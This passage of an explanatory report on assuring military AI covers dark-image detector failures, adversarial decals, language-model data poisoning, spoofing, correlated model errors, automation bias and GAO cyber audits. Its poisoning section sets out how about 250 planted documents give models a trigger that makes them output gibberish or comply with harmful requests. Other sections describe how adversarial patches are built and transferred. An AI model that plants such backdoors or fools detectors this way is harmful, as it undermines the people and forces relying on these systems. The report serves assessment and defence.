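Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tried to improve the detectors by training them further on moderately dark images. This raised recall in the darkest condition by 6 to 19 percentage points, but it made some detectors worse in other conditions, and the improvement did not carry over to real night photographs. The authors are high-school students and their paper is a preprint, so the exact figures deserve some caution until another team repeats the work. They published their code and results, which makes the work easy to repeat.

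Outside such controlled tests, it is difficult to tell which change caused a failure. Aerial detectors also lose accuracy in a new region, where buildings, vegetation, vehicles and light may all differ. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks can't separate these causes. An engineer who knows only that a detector did badly in a new country can't tell whether to replace the camera, the training data or the model.

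Military approval procedures can miss this problem. The US Department of Defense rates new technology on a scale of nine readiness levels, from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that a model can reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training data. They report no experiment, but the radar results support their argument, because a demonstration on open ground would have shown SARATR-X at its best.

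### Rare targets and false alerts

A detector can become much less useful even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it finds 95% of targets and falsely flags 1% of other objects. During trials on a range, one object in ten is a target. Among 100,000 objects, the detector flags 9,500 of the 10,000 targets and 900 of the 90,000 other objects, so 91% of its 10,400 alerts are right.

The force then installs the same detector on an aircraft that watches a city, where one object in a thousand is a target. Among 100,000 objects, the detector flags 95 of the 100 targets and 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, are correct.

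In general, if b is the share of objects that are targets (the base rate), s the share of targets that the detector finds and f the share of other objects that it falsely flags, the share of alerts that are right is:

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

When targets are rare, the share of alerts that are right depends mostly on f, the share of non-targets that the detector flags. To make 91% of alerts right over the city, the developers would have to cut f from 1% to about 0.009%, or one object in 11,000. Under the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, proving this would require the detector to examine about 33,000 non-targets without flagging any. Raising the confidence threshold reduces f without retraining, but the detector then misses more real targets.

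The same detector, with the same valid test results, can therefore produce much more reliable alerts on one platform than on another. An authority can reuse s and f from one platform's tests for another platform if the images are similar, but it has to estimate b again for each mission. In war, b may change within hours as forces move or civilians return to a town.

### Patterns that fool more than one model

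An image model turns pixel values into a score for each label. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which pixel changes most lower the score for "vehicle" and combine them into a pattern. Models trained for the same task on similar images tend to learn similar features, so a pattern that suppresses a feature in one model often suppresses it in another. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker who has never seen a force's model may therefore be able to fool it with a pattern developed on a public model.

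If platforms run identical models, an attacker doesn't need a pattern that transfers between different models, but the pattern still has to work from each platform's height and angle and through its camera.

Researchers soon tested these patterns on physical objects. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, credit Brown and colleagues with the adversarial patch, a small area of an image that can determine a classifier's answer whatever else the image shows. Other teams printed patterns on spectacle frames to attack face recognition, altered road signs, and hid a person from a detector at ground level. Attacks on overhead cameras had mixed results. One team put patches on and around cars and reported that they worked. Of two later teams, one found a large gap between how patterns performed in computer tests and when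 printed, and the other concluded that the threat might be smaller than earlier work had suggested.

Recent experiments show that how well an attack transfers from one detector to another varies greatly, even within one family of detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) tests clothing patterns meant to hide pedestrians from surveillance cameras. The researchers designed their pattern on YOLO-v2, a detector from 2017, where it succeeded about 90% of the time. They then tested it on three newer versions, using computer-rendered images of people. YOLO-v8n, from 2023, still found 64% of the people and YOLO-v10n, from 2024, found 67%, but YOLO-v12n, from 2025, found 92%. Against six of the seven older patterns in the comparison, all three newer detectors found at least 92% of the people.

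Replacing the detector thus helped a great deal in one case and less in the other two. The experiment doesn't show why YOLO-v12n held up better, since it differs from the others in several ways. The paper gives conflicting figures for Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design. The text reports success rates of 4% to 30% for patterns designed on YOLO models, but a comparison elsewhere in the paper reports 77% to 79% for one such pattern, so neither range is reliable.

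Two other papers report stronger transfer. According to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches designed on YOLO detectors also worked on Faster R-CNN, and vice versa. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches designed on two detectors at once that also degraded other detectors. They still worked after being printed and photographed. Each paper's purpose is to show that its new attack works, so the results are probably towards the upper end of what an attacker could expect.

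Shrestha and colleagues took more account of practical limits. Their attacker sticks a printed decal on the roof of a vehicle, where it is visible to an aircraft from almost directly above. They measured which colours their printer could produce, limited the decal to the size of a flat panel and removed detail too fine for the camera to resolve. They designed the decals using one detector and one segmentation model (which labels every pixel in an image), then tested them on other models in simulated flights. They repeated the tests with a control decal of the same size.

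The decals beat the control by at most 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors. Between half and nine-tenths of their apparent success came from having any object on the roof. A study without such a control could easily attribute an effect to the pattern that a plain sheet of vinyl would also have produced.

Segmentation models were more vulnerable, and on some of them the decals worked much better than the control. The attack also had appreciable success against CLIPSeg, a vision-language model that looks for whatever a text prompt names, although the researchers had not used it to design the decals. On the segmentation model they had used, the attack succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but under 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded beyond 60 degrees from the vertical. The same decal could therefore defeat the model on a low-flying drone but have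 no effect on the same model in an aircraft flying higher.

Height protects a platform in this case because its camera can no longer resolve the pattern. A force that also fits a sharper camera can't count on the same protection.

An attack pattern is also less effective when it has to work everywhere. Shrestha and colleagues tuned one pattern to a single image, without the limits of printing, and it erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A pattern that had to work for every vehicle, height and position erased 6.5%. A successful attack on one image is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work against a fleet.

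The team then printed a decal, put it on two model vehicles and photographed them. The attack never succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% that the simulation predicted. The result is therefore consistent both with an attack that fails in the physical world and with one that works as well as predicted. The pairs also came from only seven poses, so they are less informative than 21 unrelated trials. One attack succeeded from closer range, outside the tested heights.

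The result of another small trial depends on how success is defined. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a printed patch made the YOLOv5 detector mistake a bottle for a chair and for a television screen. On two new bottles, the detector kept the right label but drew the box in the wrong place. A misplaced box might not matter to a surveillance analyst, but software that aims at the centre of the box would miss.

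Defences are also hard to judge because a model can seem immune when the attack on it is weak. Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on one segmentation model had a success rate of only 0.5% because their optimisation had gone wrong. After they fixed it, the decal beat the control by 5.6 points. A supplier whose model survives a weak attack may report the same false immunity. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) warns that no single defence covers every kind of attack and that some defences reduce ordinary performance.

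None of these success rates predicts what would happen in combat. An enemy would have months to test patterns, perhaps on a captured drone, and could add smoke, netting and decoys, all of which would raise the success rate. But the pattern would be hard to keep clean and visible on muddy vehicles that turn and take cover, which would lower it. Experiments with clean decals and willing test subjects cannot show which effect matters more.

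### Poisoned training data and inherited backdoors

An attacker who can alter training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Large language models are exposed to this attack because developers train them on text from the public web, which anyone can add to.

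*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

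The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received training data in proportion to their size, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half were all of the two smaller sizes and received either half or double the proportionate amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the attack's success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger.

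The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, as one earlier study assumed, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. The hidden behaviour here was more dangerous, because the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and that varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still refused harmful requests, and they scored about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models.

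This result is a problem for shared assurance, because if an authority tests a language model once for ten programmes, all ten rely on a test that probably did not contain the trigger. Ten separate tests of the same kind would miss it as well. Testing once saves money, which the authority would do better to spend on tracing the training data or on a different kind of search.

Each programme typically fine-tunes the foundation model on its own data, such as maintenance manuals or intelligence reports, and the backdoor may not survive this process. If it does, one poisoned dataset has compromised several systems, and the same trigger works on all of them.

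The experiments so far do not show how often this happens. Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which made it switch from English to German after the trigger. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. One mixture's backdoor faded faster than another's at first but was later the stronger of the two, so an early measurement would have ranked them wrongly. The researchers drew no general conclusion because they had only three mixtures to compare.

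Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the full process that turns a raw model into a finished assistant. They discuss two earlier studies and call the evidence inconclusive. One found backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived such training, but its larger models were trained on less text than developers would normally use. The other, by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during the first stage of training.

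Further training on clean data is therefore a partial defence, and there is no reliable figure for how well it works. An engineer can't assume that fine-tuning on a few thousand military documents will either remove a backdoor or leave it working. The team suggests filtering the data before training and searching the finished model for hidden behaviour, but did not measure how well either would work.

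The experiments also tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish. Users of a planning tool would notice gibberish at once, and it would be a nuisance. A backdoor that made the tool overlook one type of launcher would do more damage, but the experiments don't establish how many documents that would take. The result for language models also doesn't establish a number for vision models. Someone who can edit web pages may be unable to reach a classified set of aerial images, but could still affect a public model that developers adapt for military use.

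### False navigation signals and faulty chips

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a false signal that shifts one arrival time by a millionth of a second changes the apparent distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. Jamming drowns out the real signals and usually leaves the receiver without a position, which the vehicle can detect. Spoofing, the sending of false signals, gives the receiver a wrong position that looks valid, so the vehicle may go to the wrong place even when its autonomy software is working correctly.

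The format of open civilian signals is public, which makes them easier to imitate than encrypted military signals such as M-code. Encryption stops an enemy from composing a new signal, but doesn't by itself stop them from recording a real one and rebroadcasting it with a delay.

A bench test can measure how a receiver reacts as a false position moves gradually away from the true one. The result holds for every platform with the same receiver and software, but the consequences vary because they depend on what else the vehicle can check its position against. Many vehicles carry inertial sensors, which estimate position from measured acceleration and rotation, without any outside signal.

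Suppose the inertial estimate drifts by up to a kilometre an hour, and the software raises an alarm if the satellite position moves away from it faster than that. An attacker can still shift the position by up to about 170 metres in ten minutes without triggering the alarm. That error may be harmless for a ship in open water, but it would make a munition miss its target. Testing the receiver alone can't establish either outcome.

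Faults in a chip can change a model's output without any change to its input or code. Radiation, heat or ageing can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, which no user would notice. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns 0.5 into about 170 trillion trillion trillion, and one such weight can overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

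The effect of a fault also depends on the number format of the model's weights. Developers often compress weights to 8-bit whole numbers so that the model fits on a small computer. A single flipped bit can then change a weight by at most 128 steps out of 256. The same model can therefore react very differently to the same fault on a server and on a drone, so a fault test on one does not cover the other.

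Error-correcting memory repairs the most common fault, a single wrong bit in a stored number, but it doesn't help if the processor reads the right numbers and adds them incorrectly. Software can also reject values outside the normal range, which blocks extremely large weights but not moderately wrong ones. The earlier calculations show the worst effect one wrong bit can have. How often a fault changes the label the model gives a vehicle depends on the model, the chip and the surroundings, so engineers have to measure it by deliberately introducing faults and running the model each time.

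Random faults mostly affect one machine at a time. Radiation may flip a bit in one drone's computer, but it is unlikely to flip the same bit in ten drones within the same hour, so a second onboard computer is a good safeguard. A design defect, however, is present in every copy of the chip. If a calculation triggers the defect, two identical computers give the same wrong answer, and comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

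## Experiments on whether a second model or a human operator catches the error

Armed forces often guard against a faulty component by adding a backup, such as another supplier's system or a person who checks the output. A backup helps only if it works when the main system fails. The most important figure is therefore the share of the main system's errors that the backup repeats or misses. A backup that is right 99.9% of the time can still fail on every input that the main system gets wrong.

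### Separately written programs

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safe by running several separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system from the same specification. The program read radar reflections, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

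Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255 cases, and eight programs failed at once on two of them.

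Having the teams work in different places gave little protection against shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them, so it would have been useless as a backup. The Irvine program was right more than 99.9% of the time, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

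Many of the shared mistakes involved geometry. A program can check whether three radar points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student remembered only one of these two cases. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and the students named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are difficult for everyone. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

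*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that voting still helped. Groups of three programs, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times in a million on average, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate roughly fortyfold.

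They wrote the reply because the experiment had angered supporters of the technique, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. The critics, as quoted in the reply, objected that students had written small programs as a class project, without a strict development method. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

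Knight and Leveson answered that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their strongest evidence came from a NASA study of 20 programs written at four universities. The team that analysed those programs included one of the critics, and it also rejected independence.

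Knight and Leveson's finding survived the dispute, but it was only that separate versions of one short program did not fail independently. They never claimed that separate versions were useless. Nobody had shown whether a stricter process would remove the shared faults.

Experiments can't settle the question for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent at the level of reliability these systems need. In practice, for example, US aviation rules allow critical airliner systems about one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

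Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that write and test software from written instructions. They had 23 language models, running in five agent systems, each write the missile-defence program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million random cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

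Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, for instance when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by models from several companies. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same cases.

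Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is worthwhile, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million. Much of this gain came from overruling one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting did much less about the shared mistake. A program chosen at random had a 56% chance of passing all million cases, compared with 68% for a group of three, and the worst group failed on 419 cases. Voting therefore protects well against one bad supplier but poorly against a mistake that two of the three make.

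### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

A force that consults two language models usually hopes that a disagreement between them will reveal an error, but this check fails if both give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the corresponding rates were 42% and 13%.

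These percentages do not measure how often both models are wrong. Suppose that each of two models is wrong on 10% of questions and that both are wrong on 5%. If they agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer on 3% of all questions, and an operator who compares their answers gets no warning. On another 2%, both are wrong but their answers differ, so the operator knows that at least one model is wrong.

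In the larger set, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on errors by about eight percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about seven. Models of similar size also agreed more. Kim and colleagues also found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Two programmes that each buy the most accurate model available may therefore get models that make similar mistakes.

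A buyer who counts suppliers can also overestimate how independent two models are. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a direct relationship between the two.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one language model marks another's answers. The marking model accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also marks correct answers as wrong when it would have erred, which lowers the scores of more accurate models. An authority that uses a language model to evaluate military software could therefore miss errors that the evaluator shares with the software. If the authority uses the same evaluator for every programme, the evaluator becomes a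 common cause of failure.

Buyers would benefit from knowing in advance which models are likely to share mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how small a compression program could make two models' answers when it compressed them together. Texts that share patterns compress to a smaller size this way. They corrected for how often each character occurred, then compared the results with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

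Pairs with less similar text shared fewer mistakes. Above-chance agreement on wrong answers was 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar. The direction was the same on all ten tests. But once Tieman and Markou adjusted for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their texts, the average rank correlation was only −0.22, so compression explains roughly 5% of the remaining variation in the pairs' ranking. On six of the ten tests, the result alone could have been due to chance.

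A buyer could use the method to shortlist backups, since it needs only samples of text and no access to a model's weights. It can't replace testing the chosen pair on the actual task, because even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance, and neither the prompts nor the tests involved military work.

### Why correlated forecasts are not a joint-failure rate

Commanders and intelligence staff also need probabilities, such as the chance that an enemy will attack within a month. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from three companies to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The outcomes were already known, but the prompts did not reveal them. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and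 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, but the average correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the questions most likely to be affected.

These correlations don't fit the formula for two systems that fail together, which requires a correlation between failures that either happen or don't. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The same outcome enters both models' errors, so the errors can be strongly correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated.

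Suppose an event happens half the time and two forecasters know nothing about it. Each tosses a coin to decide whether to answer 40% or 60%. If the event happens, both forecasts are too low, each by 40 or 60 percentage points. If it doesn't happen, both are too high, again each by 40 or 60 points. The correlation between the errors is 0.96, although the coin tosses are independent.

If a forecast counts as a failure when it is on the wrong side of 50%, each forecaster fails half the time and both fail a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. Putting 0.96 into the formula would give a joint-failure rate of 49%, almost twice the true rate. To find the real rate for GPT-4o and Claude, a researcher would have to define failure and then count the questions on which both models failed.

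The correlations are also hard to compare with those of people. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier research calculated errors in the same way and on similar questions. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

In the same data, all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias, because all three erred in the same direction. The Metaculus community's forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models' and would have been a better check than a second or third model.

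This shared bias could be dangerous in a crisis. If two rival governments each asked a language model whether the other was about to attack, both might receive an estimate that was too high. Each side's precautions could then look to the other like preparations for war. Buying models from different companies would not prevent this if their models shared the bias. Spiro's questions covered many subjects, including technology, health and the economy, so the size and even the direction of the bias could differ for questions about war.

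### How much agreement is too much

Kim and colleagues compared the models' agreement with random choice among the wrong options, which assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. A good exam question often has one wrong option that looks right, so two models with no common component may both choose it. When Jo and colleagues corrected for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

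The result also depends on which models are compared. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forest models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they analysed only these models, they found almost no excess agreement, because the forests' shared errors made those cases look difficult. The excess agreement appeared when they added other types of model, which got some of those cases right. They found the same pattern when they analysed OpenAI's language models alone and then with other companies' models.

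Similarly, a military tester who compared only detectors that use ordinary cameras could wrongly blame difficult images for their shared failure at dusk. Including a thermal-camera model in the comparison could correct this mistake.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming that the models influence or resemble each other. Agreement statistics alone therefore can't establish why two models fail together. Tieman and Markou reduce this problem by using the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model is to choose each wrong answer to a question, but their method can't detect a blind spot that all 38 models share.

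A tester can choose a backup without these baselines by running both systems on inputs from the intended mission and counting how many of the main system's failures the backup shares. But good systems fail rarely, so there may be few failures to count. If the main system errs on 1% of 10,000 images and the backup also errs on 30 of those 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 22% and 40%. Narrowing that range requires more images, preferably of the kind on which the main system tends to fail.

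### People who check the machine

A human check may be more independent than a second model, because a person recognises an aircraft differently from a neural network. However, an operator usually knows what the machine has recommended, which makes the check less independent. Automation bias makes people accept wrong advice, while algorithm aversion makes them reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

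In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both problems in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They cite the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, in which an automated identification system contributed to three deaths, as one reason for the research. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They gave a first answer, received advice they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

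People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator worse at catching the AI's errors than no introduction would, although the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

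Evidence from military personnel is much scarcer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

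Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

When the AI was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice rounds.

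The share of machine errors that got past the participants was probably higher. Kahn and colleagues count automation bias only when a person switches to the wrong answer, which leaves out anyone who was already wrong and whose mistake the AI confirmed. Such cases may have been common, since in the practice rounds the civilians identified only 52% of aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, and the cadets 77%. An operator who can't do the task is a poor backup even if he ignores the machine.

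The figures for algorithm aversion have a similar weakness. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%. Judging by the number of trials, these percentages probably include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The researchers also caution that participants may have refused to switch because they were confident in their own answer, not because they distrusted the AI. The similarity between the groups is therefore weak evidence that military training does not change aversion.

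The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they heard it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The civilians hardly responded to either description.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, and it is usually sensible to trust a tested system more. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. The same could happen when a component passes its tests on one platform and then moves to another where those tests no longer apply. Operators told only that it has been approved may check it less carefully, even though it needs more checking on the new platform.

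The experiment cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference between the groups. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar. The cadets all came from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and none had yet served as an officer. A tired operator in combat, with hundreds of alerts to review, might behave very differently.

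The conditions also made it easier for participants to catch the machine's errors, because they formed their own opinion before hearing the machine's and could see the aircraft's features clearly. Many real operators see the machine's label first, or see only a symbol on a screen. They may have no separate evidence to correct the label.

People may also check less carefully as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a targeting aid errs 2% of the time and its operator misses a fifth of the errors, so 0.4% of its outputs are uncorrected errors. If a better version errs 1% of the time, but the operator trusts it more and misses half of the errors, uncorrected errors rise to 0.5% of outputs.

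None of these experiments tested what happens when the machine fails to raise an alert. An operator can question a wrong label, but if a detector misses everyone in a dark image, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani's did, the operator has to notice without prompting that detections are missing. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

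It is also unclear whether people gradually adopt a model's errors outside the laboratory. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards those of the language models, but no more than one would expect as both approached the true outcome. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it does not rule out that the models influenced the forecasters. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and may copy a model less readily than a busy staff officer would.

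Human operators can also share a common cause of failure. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation may instruct staff, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Every operator who follows those procedures will then pass the same errors, even if each would have judged the evidence well alone, so adding a second operator who follows them would achieve little.

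Giving people more freedom to overrule the machine has its own risks. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

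## Audits and surveys across many defence programmes

Audits give a better idea than experiments of how often real programmes share a weakness, because auditors examine many programmes at once. Experiments can show only that two systems fail together under certain conditions. GAO's audits are the main evidence of this kind on the US Department of Defense, but they can't show whether British, European or other forces have the same problems.

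A recurring problem can be technical, such as several weapons sending passwords over unencrypted links, or managerial, such as several programme offices knowing about such links and leaving them in place. Engineers may be able to fix the links with one secure component, but that wouldn't stop an office from ignoring its test results.

### Cyber tests of weapons

The most direct evidence of recurring technical weaknesses comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Its auditors read reports of cyber tests on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, in which specialists posed as attackers and tried to break into the weapons' computers. They also interviewed officials from nine major programmes, chosen to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to other systems. OODA Loop (2018) quotes the main finding that testers "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities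 in nearly all weapons systems" under development. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

The testers mostly used simple methods. They exploited badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications, and several teams got past a weapon's defences with free information or software from the internet. Some looked up a password online and gained administrator privileges over software. One system limited ordinary users' rights but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

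Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and operators missed another that made no effort to hide. When testers rebooted one system, its operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for it. Another system's alarm correctly flagged the intrusion, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

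These findings show that the same kinds of weakness recur, but not that one faulty component caused them. GAO stated that each of its examples is unique to one system. Separate teams may have made the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Shared products probably explain some cases, because many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its vulnerabilities, and a password that strangers can find online is likely to be one that the supplier ships with every copy. GAO withheld the names of the weapons for security reasons, so outsiders can't count how many contained the same vulnerable product.

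The testing methods also make simple weaknesses look more dominant than they are. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, so testers looked for the easiest way in. Weak passwords will therefore appear in many reports, even if each weapon also has deeper flaws of its own that testers had no time to find. The tests were also poorly suited to finding shared hardware faults, because they did not cover counterfeit parts and generally left out special components such as industrial control systems. In several tests, the weapon's links to other systems were limited or simulated, which would hide an attack that spreads from one system to the next.

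Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and officials from the National Security Agency disagreed, since an enemy can spend months or years on a target and isn't limited by a test budget. The dispute was about how likely an attack is, and neither side denied that the weaknesses existed.

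The same audit contains strong evidence of management failure. One programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and testers used the others to take control of the system. Its officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. Many officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber assessment. As evidence, officials at one defence agency could point only to a list of the security controls they had installed. A common checklist for every programme would not have corrected this belief, because the testers routinely defeated controls that were present but badly set up.

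The test results are now old and mostly describe weapons designed before 2014, when the department began a more concerted effort on weapon cybersecurity. By 2018 it had issued or updated at least 15 policies, but GAO thought it too early to judge their effect. Congress had also ordered an evaluation of every weapon system's cyber vulnerabilities by the end of 2019. A GAO review published in September 2026 covers 18 major administrative IT programmes instead of weapons. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs*, three had no approved cybersecurity strategy, and six had no plan to meet the department's 2027 deadline for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. These figures measure planning, so they don't show whether testers could still break in as easily as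 before.

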